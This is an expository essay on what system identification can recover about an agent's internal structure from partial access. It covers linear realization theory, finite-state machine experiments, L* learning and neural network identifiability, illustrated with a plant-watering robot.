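# Inferring an agent's internal structure from partial access: what system identification can and cannot recover

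## Levels of access to an agent and levels of knowledge about it

System identification is the engineering discipline of building mathematical models of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. An engineer can study how an aircraft wing vibrates by shaking its tip, recording the acceleration, and searching for a model that reproduces the record. An agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a robot or a language model. An observer faces a similar problem when using a long record of an agent's behaviour, or a view of some of its internal workings, to infer what the agent believes, what it prefers, and whether its beliefs and preferences are held in separate parts of it.

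Stuart Armstrong (2020) brought the two problems together in *Learning human preferences*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, and credited Rebecca Gorman with the idea. He wanted to work out human preferences, but his scheme fits any agent. It sorts what an observer can know into three levels.

### One agent, three levels

A robot that waters a single houseplant can illustrate the levels of access and knowledge. Each morning a sensor in the pot sends the robot a reading, "dry" or "damp", and the robot either waters or waits. It has three modules. The first turns the reading into a probability that the soil is dry, which is 0.9 after "dry" and 0.2 after "damp" because the sensor makes mistakes. The second stores two penalties, 1 for leaving a dry plant unwatered and 0.4 for watering a plant that did not need it. The third multiplies each penalty by the probability of incurring it and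 outputs the action with the lower expected penalty. After a "dry" reading, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.9 and watering has one of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the robot waters. After a "damp" reading, the expected penalty is 0.2 for waiting and 0.32 for watering, so it waits.

Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the robot's policy, the full map from situations to actions. This robot waters after "dry" and waits after "damp". White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm. The observer sees three modules, the numbers in them, the arithmetic, and which module feeds which, but no names. A commenter under the post compared this to stepping through source code in a debugger with every variable name replaced by a random string. Structured white-box knowledge, as Armstrong calls it, adds the names, which he calls tags: "beliefs" for the module with the probabilities, "preferences" for the one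 with the costs, and "action selection" for the one that compares. An observer without the tags could predict the robot perfectly, even after someone overwrote one of its stored numbers, and still not know that the 0.4 represents an aversion to waste.

The same commenter doubted that there is always something to tag. Perhaps no variable in the code corresponds to a preference, and onlookers calculate "preferences" from many variables at once. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, and added that even the programmer's labels might not be the most useful ones. On that view, the tag depends on both the code and what the onlooker means by "preference".

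Access differs from knowledge, though the levels have the same names. Full black-box access means being able to run the agent in any environment without inspecting its internals. Armstrong claims that complete access at one level gives complete knowledge at that level, because someone who can run the agent on every input can, at least in principle, record every output. The number of trials required can make this impractical. The watering robot needs two, but a version whose action depended on its last thirty readings would need 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

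So the claim is close to a tautology, but it is useful for showing two difficulties. An observer may have access at one level and want knowledge at a higher one, as when someone knows the robot's policy and wants to know its costs. Or the observer may have seen only part of a level and want the rest, like an owner who has watched the robot only on dry mornings. Most real cases involve both difficulties. Armstrong uses the term "grey-box" for mixed access, such as the access people have to each other. They see some behaviour and use a theory of mind to supply some of the tags, so when a speaker freezes on stage, the audience infers fear.

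### How engineers identify a system

The control engineer Lotfi Zadeh coined the term "system identification" in 1956, according to *Perspectives on System Identification*, a survey by Ljung, one of the field's main textbook authors. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show the procedure as a loop: design an experiment, choose a set of models and a criterion of fit, calculate the best model, validate it, and revise the earlier choices if it fails.

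The class of models has a list of adjustable parameters, usually written θ. Each setting of θ is one model and predicts an output ŷ(t|θ) at time t. For the watering robot, the class might be "all robots with this three-module design", in which case θ consists of two probabilities and two costs.

Knowledge of a system also depends on the inputs used to test it. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, insist that the experiment cover the whole range in which the model will be used. A few points determine a linear system, which is like a flat surface, but a nonlinear one can bend in any way between and beyond those points, and the data carry no information about it outside the sampled region.

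Fitting means choosing the θ whose predictions lie closest to the measured outputs y(t), typically by least squares:

$$\hat\theta_N = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \| y(t) - \hat y(t\mid\theta) \|^2 .$$

For an agent with two possible actions the sum just counts the occasions on which model and agent disagree.

A good fit alone is weak evidence for a model, since a flexible enough model class will fit almost anything. The model has to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. For ordinary curve fitting, Ljung's rule of thumb is that the expected squared error on fresh data is about (1 + 2d/N) times the error on the data used for fitting, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of observations. With ten parameters and a hundred observations, the expected squared error is about 20 per cent higher on fresh data than on the fitting data.

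The model that system identification selects need not be true. A wider class of models comes closer to the real system but also fits more noise, and Ljung shows that the best compromise is typically a class that does not contain the real system. He concludes that engineers should aim for reasonable approximations. That is sensible advice for controlling a chemical plant, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know an agent's preferences. That person cares about the model's internal structure itself, which can be wrong even when the model predicts well.

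The two literatures also use colours differently. Ljung's colours describe how much prior knowledge went into a model, while Armstrong's describe how much of the agent the observer can see. Ljung calls a model white if an engineer wrote it down from physical laws, grey-box if it combines physical insight with fitted parameters, and black-box if it is a flexible function with no physics in it.

### Identifiability and observational equivalence

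Suppose an observer with full black-box access fits the three-module class to the watering robot. The true parameters reproduce its policy, but so do others. For example, a second robot could have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and both costs at 0.5. After "dry", its expected cost is 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for watering, so it waters. After "damp", the expected costs are 0.05 and 0.45, so it waits. This robot is less certain after a "dry" reading and gives more relative weight to wasted water, but the observer cannot distinguish it from the first however much data they collect, because both robots respond the same way to every reading the sensor can send.

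In *Identification*, an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same thing for practically every possible observation. A model class is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. A feature can be identifiable even when the whole structure is not, if all observationally equivalent structures share that feature.

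The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability" in 1949 to keep this problem apart from the ordinary one of small samples, as Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, recount. More data cure a small sample. They do nothing for two structures that would produce identical data for ever. The general definition that Basse and Bojinov propose has three ingredients:

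- a set of candidates, containing everything that might be the real system;
- an observation mapping, which takes each candidate to what the observer would see if it were the real one;
- an estimand mapping, which takes each candidate to the value of the quantity the observer wants.

The quantity is identifiable from a given observation if it has the same value in every candidate that would produce that observation. Otherwise the observer can determine only its identification region, the set of values that the data and the assumptions allow.

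This definition fits agents well. The level of access determines the observation mapping. Black-box access maps an agent to its policy, and white-box access maps it to its algorithm. Assumptions about the agent narrow the set of candidates.

We cannot identify the robot's probabilities or the ratio of its costs from its policy. If we assume that both costs are positive, however, we can infer that the robot considers dry soil more likely after a "dry" reading than after a "damp" one. With positive costs, it waters exactly when its probability of dry soil exceeds a threshold, the cost of waste divided by the sum of the two costs. Since it waters after "dry" and waits after "damp", the first probability must be above the threshold and the second below it. Without the assumption, we cannot infer even this, because negating both costs (so that the robot counts a parched plant as a gain) and swapping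 the two probabilities leaves the policy unchanged.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call an assumption like "both costs are positive" a normative assumption, meaning one about the agent's values or biases that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong later used a broader term, structural assumption, which also covers assumptions about beliefs and about how the agent's parts fit together.

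Identifiability can also depend on what the observer happens to see. If the robot had watered every morning regardless of the reading, both probabilities would lie above the threshold and the observer could not tell which was larger, even with positive costs. Basse and Bojinov therefore distinguish a quantity that is identifiable at one observation from one that is identifiable everywhere.

### Choosing among equivalent models

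An observer who needs a single model must choose on grounds other than fit, and Armstrong lists three ways of doing so.

Engineers mostly use a model's purpose to decide what it should cover. Schoukens and Ljung recommend a model that covers the situations important to the application and nothing more, and Hjalmarsson (2009) adds that a good experiment may even conceal properties that are irrelevant to the application. This assumes that the user knows the purpose in advance and that the differences between rival models will never matter to it. For forecasting how much water the robot will use, its two parameter settings are interchangeable. But they predict different actions if the owner fits a new sensor with a third reading, "unsure", which sets the probability of dry soil to 0.4. On that reading, the robot waters under the original costs (expected cost 0.24, against 0.4 for waiting) but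 waits under equal costs of 0.5 (expected cost 0.2, against 0.3 for watering).

Another way, which engineers call the grey-box approach, is to fix a class of models beforehand and use the data only to choose a model within it. Ljung's example is an electric heater in a tank of water. No linear model from voltage to temperature will work, but heating power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a linear model from squared voltage to temperature has a good chance. This approach assumes that the class contains the real system or something near it. Schoukens and Ljung warn that when it does not, the error can corrupt the estimates of physically meaningful parameters. With an agent, a mistake about preferences can similarly cause a mistake about beliefs. An observer who wrongly assumed that the robot's two costs were equal, and saw it water when its internal probability was 0.4, would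 conclude that the probability was above one half.

Simplicity is the remaining criterion. Ljung calls "Nature is Simple" a prejudice, but one that engineers need to avoid mistaking noise for signal. In practice, they apply it by penalizing complicated models. Philosophers and computer scientists have a more general version, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the model. Anyone who relies on it assumes that shorter descriptions are more likely to be true and that there is a right language to write them in. The second assumption is a problem because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, for any candidate, one can devise a language in which it has the shortest description. Armstrong still thinks simplicity is very effective for getting from a policy to an algorithm, but he denies that it is enough for assigning tags, based on the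 theorem in the Occam's razor paper.

### Terms for behaviour and for the inside of an agent

Armstrong and Mindermann define the behavioural terms exactly. They describe an environment by its possible states, the available actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a function from states to actions, like the robot's two-line table. For an agent with memory, the state can include the whole history. A reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every pair of state and action. The robot's reward function assigns −1 to waiting when the soil is dry, −0.4 to watering when it is damp, and 0 to everything else. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. The robot's planner consists of the modules for beliefs and action selection.

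A world model is a representation of how the environment responds to actions. If the robot stored the entry "dry soil, once watered, is damp the next morning with probability 0.95", it would be part of a world model, and the robot could use it to plan a week ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term for a description of the environment, whether or not the agent contains that description.

Intervening means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what changes. The variable can be outside the agent, as when someone pours water into the pot and watches whether the robot then waits, or inside it. An observer who could overwrite the robot's probability with 0.4 could distinguish the two parameter settings that no sensor reading can separate, even without seeing anything else inside the robot.

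The remaining terms belong to neural networks. Suppose the robot has a camera instead of its sensor, and a small network that turns a photograph of the pot into the probability that the soil is dry. To do this, the network computes, say, fifty intermediate numbers. These are its activations for that photograph. They differ from one photograph to the next, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from activations. For example, the researcher could photograph a thousand pots, measure the moisture of each by hand, fit a weighted sum of the fifty numbers to the measurements, and test the sum on new pots. If it predicts their moisture, the activations contain information about moisture. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. To test that, the researcher would have to change the activations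 and see whether the robot's action changes.

### Theorems, experiments with known answers, and measurements in use

A theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions. If it proves that two agents are observationally equivalent under some kind of access, no method limited to that access can tell them apart, however much data it has. Distinguishing them requires more access or another assumption. But a theorem cannot establish that its assumptions hold for a particular person or machine. Armstrong and Mindermann, for instance, assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, which nobody has about a human being. Because a real observer knows less, this assumption strengthens the conclusion of a proof that something cannot be recovered and weakens the conclusion of a proof that it can.

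In experiments with known answers, researchers study a system they built or trained themselves instead of relying on assumptions. Because they know its internal structure, they can count the errors of a method that isn't given this information. The results may not transfer to other agents, because these test systems tend to be small or artificial, and a structure built in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally in training.

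Deployed models, such as the language models that the public uses, are the systems people most want to understand, but no one knows their true internal structure, so researchers can't check an inferred account against it. They can check whether an inferred preference predicts choices on new questions, whether repeated measurements agree, and, if they have access to the model's internals, whether an intervention has the effect that their account predicts. An account that passes all these checks deserves some trust as a predictor, but another account that attributes different beliefs and preferences to the model may pass them equally well.

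## Theorems on recovering internal mechanisms from inputs and outputs

An observer with only black-box access can't determine the watering robot's probabilities and costs, because different settings of them give the same policy. Behaviour does determine other facts about a mechanism, and between the 1950s and the 1990s mathematicians worked out which ones for linear systems, finite-state machines and some neural networks. Most of their theorems assume that the observer has exact and unlimited data.

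### Linear systems and the Hankel matrix

Take a second watering robot, which pours a variable amount. Each morning its sensor sends a number u(t), positive when the soil is drier than normal and negative when it is damper. The robot pours y(t) more than its standard dose, or less if y(t) is negative. It has two memories. It pours the sum of what they hold and then updates them: one keeps half its old value, the other keeps a fifth, and both add the new reading. Engineers call the list x(t) of both memories the state, and write such a model as

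$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t).$$

The matrix A carries the state from one morning to the next, B feeds the reading in, and C turns the state into a pour. For this robot

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two zeros in A mean that neither memory influences the other, so the robot has two separate modules.

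To test the robot, an observer empties both memories, sends a single reading of 1 followed by zeros, and records the pours. The pours are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which here equal 2, 0.7, 0.29, 0.133, 0.0641, .... This list is called the impulse response. Because the system is linear, its response to any other series of readings is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of the list. The impulse response therefore contains everything an observer can learn from the inputs and outputs of a robot that starts with empty memories.

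The next step is to arrange the responses in a grid, the Hankel matrix, with CA^(i+j−2)B in row i and column j:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.7 & 0.29 & \cdots \\ 0.7 & 0.29 & 0.133 & \cdots \\ 0.29 & 0.133 & 0.0641 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of H corresponds to a past reading and each row to a future pour, so H describes how past readings affect future pours. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the third row equals 0.7 times the second minus 0.1 times the first, and each later row is the same combination of the two rows before it. The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2.

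A robot's past can affect its future only through its n state variables, so the rank can't exceed n. (In symbols, H is the product of a matrix with n columns, whose rows are C, CA, CA², …, and a matrix with n rows, whose columns are B, AB, A²B, ….) Conversely, some linear system with exactly as many state variables as the rank reproduces the responses, and Ho and Kalman gave a method for building one in 1966. The rank is therefore the smallest possible number of state variables.

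Four of the robot's responses (2, 0.7, 0.29 and 0.133) are enough to calculate how fast each of its memories fades. If the robot needs only two states, each response must be a fixed combination of the two before it, so 0.29 = 0.7a + 2b and 0.133 = 0.29a + 0.7b. These give a = 0.7 and b = −0.1. The decay rates are the solutions of λ² = 0.7λ − 0.1, which are 0.5 and 0.2.

### One behaviour, several divisions into parts

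A different robot has

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After a single reading of 1, its state is (2, 0.7), then (0.7, 0.29), then (0.29, 0.133). It pours the first entry each time, so its impulse response is the same as before. But its two state variables are coupled, so each one's next value depends on the other and neither fades at its own rate.

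The coupled robot stores a two-day schedule of its own pours rather than two fading traces of the past. Its first variable, x₁ + x₂, is the sum of the original robot's memories and equals today's pour. Its second, 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, equals tomorrow's pour if today's reading is zero. An observer who has only the readings and the pours can't tell which robot is in the pot.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that this is the only kind of ambiguity among the smallest models. He called any system that reproduces a given impulse response a realization of it. Any two realizations of minimal size differ by a change of coordinates. If the first has state x and matrices A, B and C, the second has state Tx and matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T. Kalman worked in continuous time, but the discrete result has the same form. A change of coordinates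 does not change the eigenvalues of A, which in this example are the decay rates. We can therefore identify the rates 0.5 and 0.2, but not the division into two separate memories.

Behaviour can still be evidence against separate modules. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the minimal part's Jordan structure is unique, as are its eigenvalues. This structure determines whether some choice of coordinates makes every state variable evolve independently. A robot with the responses 0, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, … (k times 0.5 to the power k − 1) has no such coordinates. No finite set of separate fading memories can produce these responses, because one memory has to feed another. But behaviour cannot establish that a system was built from separate modules. Kalman shows that whenever the eigenvalues are all different, suitable coordinates separate the state variables completely, so a modular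 description exists however the builder wired the system.

The structural assumption that the memories are separate lets an observer recover much more. The responses are then a sum of one fading term per memory, and only one pair of rates fits. For each memory, though, the observer still can't separate how strongly a reading enters it from how strongly it affects the pour, and learns only the product of the two strengths. A memory that takes in readings at ten times the strength and passes them on at a tenth would produce the same responses.

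These results hold for systems whose rules stay fixed. Kalman warns that when the rules change with time, the same impulse response can have both a stable and an unstable realization. For example, suppose one robot has a single memory that halves every morning. A second robot's memory doubles every morning, but each day new readings affect that memory four times as strongly as the day before, and the memory affects the pour a quarter as strongly. Given the same readings, the two robots always pour the same amounts, even though the first memory fades and the second grows without limit. The rules of an agent that is still learning change with time, so its decay rates may not be identifiable.

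### Hidden states and uninformative inputs

If the robot also has a third store, which adds up every reading it has ever received and which nothing else in the robot uses, the matrix C becomes (1, 1, 0). Every series of readings still produces the same pour as before, so the Hankel matrix still has rank 2 and the smallest model still has two states. The observer therefore cannot detect the running total, whatever readings they feed to the sensor.

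Kalman's canonical structure theorem generalizes this. In suitable coordinates, every linear system with fixed rules splits into four parts, according to whether the input can influence a part's variables and whether those variables can influence the output. The impulse response determines the part for which both are true, up to a change of coordinates, and gives no information about the other three. In Kalman's example of complete concealment, a circuit contains an inductor and a capacitor matched so that their effects on the current cancel. The flux and charge inside the circuit change with the voltage, but if it starts from rest, measurements at its terminals are the same as those of an ordinary resistor.

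A hidden part can also be the most active part of the system. Another of Kalman's examples has four state variables, linked by a matrix with no obvious pattern. After a change of coordinates, only one of the four variables contributes to the response, and its contribution decays as e^(−t). The input also drives a variable that grows as e^(2t) but never affects the output. The system therefore has the same input-output behavior as one with a single decaying variable.

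Poorly chosen inputs hide more of the mechanism. Suppose the first two-memory robot works in a house where the readings always alternate between 1 and 0. Once it has settled, it pours 2.375 on the morning after each 1 and 0.875 on the morning after each 0. A robot with a single memory that keeps 7/19 of its value overnight (about 0.368) and takes in readings at a strength of 39/19 (about 2.053) pours exactly the same amounts. One week of irregular readings would be enough to distinguish the two robots, even though years of alternating readings would not.

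Engineers call an input persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero (leaving aside the sum with every weight zero). A constant input has order 1, because each value minus the next is zero. The alternating input has order 2, because each value equals the value two mornings later. The two-memory robot obeys the rule

$$y(t) = 0.7\,y(t-1) - 0.1\,y(t-2) + 2u(t-1) - 0.7u(t-2),$$

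which has four coefficients, and to find four coefficients from settled behaviour the observer needs an input of order 4. In general, n states require order 2n. Random readings meet the requirement for any n, while a regular routine may not meet it even for small n.

Feedback from the agent's own actions creates a similar problem. If the soil's response always made each reading exactly −0.5 times that morning's pour, then u(t) + 0.5y(t) would be zero every day. The observer could add any multiple of that sum to the robot's rule without changing any prediction, and so couldn't separate the robot's reaction to the soil from the persistence of the robot's own state. An outside disturbance, such as an owner adding a glass of water at random times, solves the problem.

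Observers also rarely have exact responses. *Identification of Linear, Discrete-Time Filters via Realization* notes that estimates from real measurements give a matrix of arbitrarily large rank, so the engineer has to reduce the rank before building a model. If the observer measures the robot's fifth response as 0.065 instead of 0.0641, the 3 × 3 block above has rank 3. Its singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, are about 2.3, 0.059 and 0.0006. Discarding the last is reasonable, but if the measurement errors were around 0.05, the robot's second memory would also be hard to tell from noise. Researchers have since measured analogous ranks in the outputs of commercial language models, which requires the same judgement about small singular values.

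A finite list of responses also can't show what the system does after the list ends. A robot with a thirty-day delay line could match the two-memory robot for a month and then pour an extra litre. *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (Tether, 1970) gives an algorithm that builds the smallest linear model from a finite list. It presents the result as a model of the unknown system's transient response, since the system might have more states or might not be linear. If the observer knows in advance that the system is linear and has at most n states, 2n exact responses are enough to determine the smallest model. Without such a bound, the rank of a finite block gives only a minimum number of states.

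### Moore's experiments on finite machines

Edward Moore met the same difficulty in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of states. The present state and the input determine the next state, and each state has a fixed output. An experimenter may send inputs and record outputs but may not look inside the machine.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out a machine from all others, because some other machine would have given the same record and would behave differently later. For example, a robot with two possible readings, "dry" and "damp", could work like a combination lock, behaving normally until it receives one particular series of thirty readings and then never watering again. There are about a billion such series, so an observer who has tried half of them and seen nothing odd could still be watching such a robot. Even trying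 all of them would not rule out a robot with a longer code.

A bound on the number of states makes identification possible in principle, because only finitely many machines remain, but that number can still be very large. A machine with ten states, two inputs and two outputs has twenty transitions, each with ten possible destinations, and each state has one of the two outputs. That makes about 10²³ possible tables, although many describe the same machine with its states renumbered. Locks also show that the time an observer needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, whatever the method.

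An experiment can also erase the information it was meant to collect. Suppose a machine starts in state p, q or r, all with the same output. The input 0 sends p and q to one state and r to a state with a different output. The input 1 sends q and r to one state and p to a state with a different output. Any two of the starting states can be distinguished, but sending 0 first merges p with q, and sending 1 first merges q with r, so no experiment on a single copy can always determine where it started. An experimenter who can reset the machine or has several copies of it doesn't have this problem.

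Moore also proved a counterpart of the linear theorem for machines in which some series of inputs leads from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can tell apart from such a machine, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring differences in how the states are named. Kalman quotes this result beside his own and remarks that the two concern the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings.

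Even when behaviour determines a machine up to renaming its states, which is a much smaller freedom than changing coordinates, it may not determine how the machine divides into parts. A robot that waters every sixth morning could have one counter that runs from 0 to 5. It could also have two independent counters, one alternating between 0 and 1 and the other cycling through 0, 1 and 2, and water on the mornings when both read 0. The two counters pass through six combinations before repeating, so both robots have six states in the same cycle, and each is a minimal machine for this behaviour. We can therefore identify the table of states from the behaviour, but we can't tell whether the robot has one module or two.

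### Angluin's L* algorithm

Moore's results leave open how to find a machine quickly. Dana Angluin solved that problem in 1987 by giving the observer more help. Her algorithm, L*, learns the set of input histories after which a machine produces a given output, using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer asks whether a particular history belongs to the set. For a watering robot, that means running it on a series of readings and seeing whether it waters. In an equivalence query, the observer proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the observer gets a counterexample, a history on which the proposed machine and the real one give different outputs.

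Suppose a robot gets readings of dry (d) or damp (w) and waters exactly when the last two were dry. L* keeps a table with pasts as rows and possible continuations as columns, and fills each cell by making a membership query.

1. It first tries the empty history, d and w. The robot waters after none of them, so L* proposes a machine with one state that never waters.
2. The reply is that this is wrong, with the counterexample dd.
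3. L* adds d and dd to its rows. The empty history and d still look alike, since the robot waters after neither. But one more dry reading leads to watering after d and not after the empty history, so they can't be the same state. L* adds "one more dry reading" as a column.
4. The table now has three distinct rows, for no dry readings in succession, one, and two or more. L* proposes the machine with those three states, and the reply is that it is correct.

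The whole process takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. The table plays the part of the Hankel matrix, with the past on one side and the future on the other, and the number of distinct rows in the complete table takes the place of the rank. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues, in *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Learning DFA*, state the cost of the method: its running time is polynomial in the number of states and in the length of the longest counterexample. (DFA stands for deterministic finite automaton, the kind of machine in question.)

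The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* assume an oracle, called the teacher, that answers both kinds of query. An observer with black-box access can answer membership queries by running the agent. But exact learning relies largely on equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed machine is exactly right, and the observer can't answer these because infinitely many machines agree with any finite set of membership answers. Equivalence queries alone would eventually identify the machine, since a learner could propose every machine in turn, but no algorithm restricted to them is fast for all machines.

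In practice the observer replaces the equivalence query with random tests. If a proposed machine is wrong on more than 1 per cent of the histories that the tests draw from, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests. Passing them is good evidence about ordinary behaviour but almost none about the thirty-reading lock, which a random test would open about once in a billion tries.

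Inferring a machine is harder for someone who can only watch it than for someone who can choose the histories. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the smallest machine consistent with a given record, or even one whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest.

### The weights of a neural network

Linear systems allow so many changes of coordinates because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. A neural network passes its sums through a nonlinear function, which rules out most of these changes.

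Take a small network with one input x, one output and h hidden units. Unit i multiplies the input by bᵢ, adds a bias cᵢ, and applies tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The output is

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

Reordering the units leaves f unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together for any unit i, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With ten units, these changes alone give about 3.7 billion settings of the weights for the same function.

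Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that there are no others, provided the network is irreducible. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the ways a network can fail this condition:

- a unit has an outgoing weight aᵢ of zero, so it never affects the output;
- a unit has an incoming weight bᵢ of zero, so the input never affects it;
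- two units have the same incoming weight and bias, or the same with both signs reversed, so one of them could do the work of both.

A network is irreducible exactly when no network of the same design with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This is again a minimality condition, and the first two ways a network can fail it correspond to Kalman's unobservable and uncontrollable states.

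So much is recoverable because tanh has poles, points at which its value becomes infinite. When x may be a complex number, these poles lie at regular intervals along a line. For a single unit, their spacing gives the size of b, their position gives c/b, and the strength of each pole gives a/b. A network's output has a set of poles for every unit, and a mathematician can separate these sets one after another. A watering robot accepts only real inputs, but exact knowledge of f at every real x also determines its values at complex x.

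*For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, by Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag, extends the result to recurrent networks, which have a state that persists over time. These networks apply the nonlinear function tanh to the linear robot's update, giving x(t+1) = tanh(Ax(t) + Bu(t)) and y(t) = Cx(t). Under conditions that almost all choices of weights meet, two such networks with the same behaviour have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from reordering and sign flips. One condition is that the entries of B, which set how strongly the input reaches each unit, are nonzero and all differ in absolute value, so B = (1, 2) meets it but B = (1, 1) does not.

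The nonlinearity therefore makes the separation of the memories identifiable. The observer could re-describe the linear robot in terms of today's and tomorrow's pours, because those sums also followed a linear rule. When each memory passes through its own tanh, the sums no longer follow a rule of the required form, so the observer can infer the zeros in A from the robot's behaviour. This requires the observer to know that the agent is a network of that design.

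For networks with many layers, Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved that a network's output on every input determines the number of layers and units and all the weights, again up to reordering and sign flips. Their conditions are stricter than Sussmann's. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and certain ratios of weights may not be simple fractions. Weights and biases drawn at random meet these conditions with probability one.

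Complete knowledge means infinitely precise knowledge, which matters more here than it might seem. Compare the networks

$$50\tanh(1.01x) - 50\tanh(0.99x) \quad\text{and}\quad 100\tanh(1.005x) - 100\tanh(0.995x).$$

Both networks are irreducible, and by Sussmann's theorem they compute different functions. Their outgoing weights differ by a factor of two, but their outputs differ by at most 0.00003 for any x, so an observer who records outputs to four decimal places could hardly tell them apart.

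### Why large trained networks may not be minimal

A random draw of weights has zero probability of being reducible, so minimality would be a safe assumption if training drew weights at random. Farrugia-Roberts objects that learning selects weights, and may select solutions that use fewer units than are available. Developers also often train networks with more units than a task needs. He argues that redundancy is likely, but doesn't measure how often exact redundancy occurs in large networks.

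Pruning, the removal of units from a trained network, provides evidence for approximate redundancy. Farrugia-Roberts describes a study in which Casper and colleagues found units with weak outputs and pairs of units with correlated outputs, removed or merged them, and adjusted the remaining weights. The networks roughly kept their performance. Such a network could meet the conditions of Sussmann's theorem exactly and still be impossible to identify in practice, like the pair of networks above.

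A network with exactly redundant units has a continuum of equivalent parameter settings instead of a finite list. For example, a unit that contributes 3 tanh(2x + 1) can be replaced by two units that both compute tanh(2x + 1), with outgoing weights of 1 and 2, or 100 and −97. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weight and bias without affecting the output. Farrugia-Roberts proves that this continuum is connected, which spare units make possible. While a spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, it can be given the same incoming weight and bias as another unit. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from the original unit to the copy without changing the output. If at least half the units are spare, at most seven straight-line steps connect any two equivalent settings.

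Behaviour then cannot determine which unit does a given job, but it does determine the network that remains after removing every exact redundancy. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that converts all equivalent networks of this design into the same network. It merges duplicate units, zeroes out useless ones, makes the incoming weights positive and sorts the units.

Modern networks can be altered in other ways without changing their outputs. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of tanh. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output the same. In the standard attention layer of a language model, the "query" and "key" matrices affect the result only through their product, so an engineer can apply any invertible change of coordinates to one and undo it in the other. This part of a nonlinear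 network therefore has the full ambiguity of the linear case. Farrugia-Roberts expects attention blocks and normalisation layers to add further redundancies, which researchers would have to catalogue before a theorem like Sussmann's could apply to such a model.

### Facts common to all equivalent models

The uniqueness theorems apply to the smallest models with a given input-output behavior, and a real agent may not be one of them. Some facts, however, hold for every model with that behavior, whatever its size.

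The most general theorem concerns memory. If a deterministic mechanism can respond differently to the same later inputs after two histories, those histories must have left it in different internal states. A robot that waters after two successive dry readings therefore has to distinguish the three kinds of history that L* found. It might do so with a counter, a copy of the last two readings, or a log of every reading. Someone with white-box access who knew its current state and rules could always work out which kind of history had occurred.

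Equivalent linear models have more in common. Every linear system that gives the two-memory robot's responses has the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.2, even if it has a hundred extra hidden variables, and each variable of the small system is a fixed weighted sum of the larger system's variables. For each unit in an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer, every equivalent network has at least one unit with the same incoming weight and bias, up to sign. If there are several such units, their outgoing weights add up to the original unit's outgoing weight after adjusting for signs.

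Equivalent models can differ in how many states they have beyond the minimum, in anything that never affects the output, and, without further assumptions, in the boundaries between modules. Their parts are also unlabeled, so even a complete set of recovered weights would not show which of them amounted to a preference.

Recovering facts about a mechanism's memory requires assuming only that the mechanism is deterministic. Recovering its eigenvalues requires assuming that it is linear, and recovering its weights requires knowing what type of network it is. A lookup table that listed an action for every possible history of thirty readings would match a tanh network's decisions for thirty mornings without containing any units.

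## Theorems on recovering preferences from behaviour

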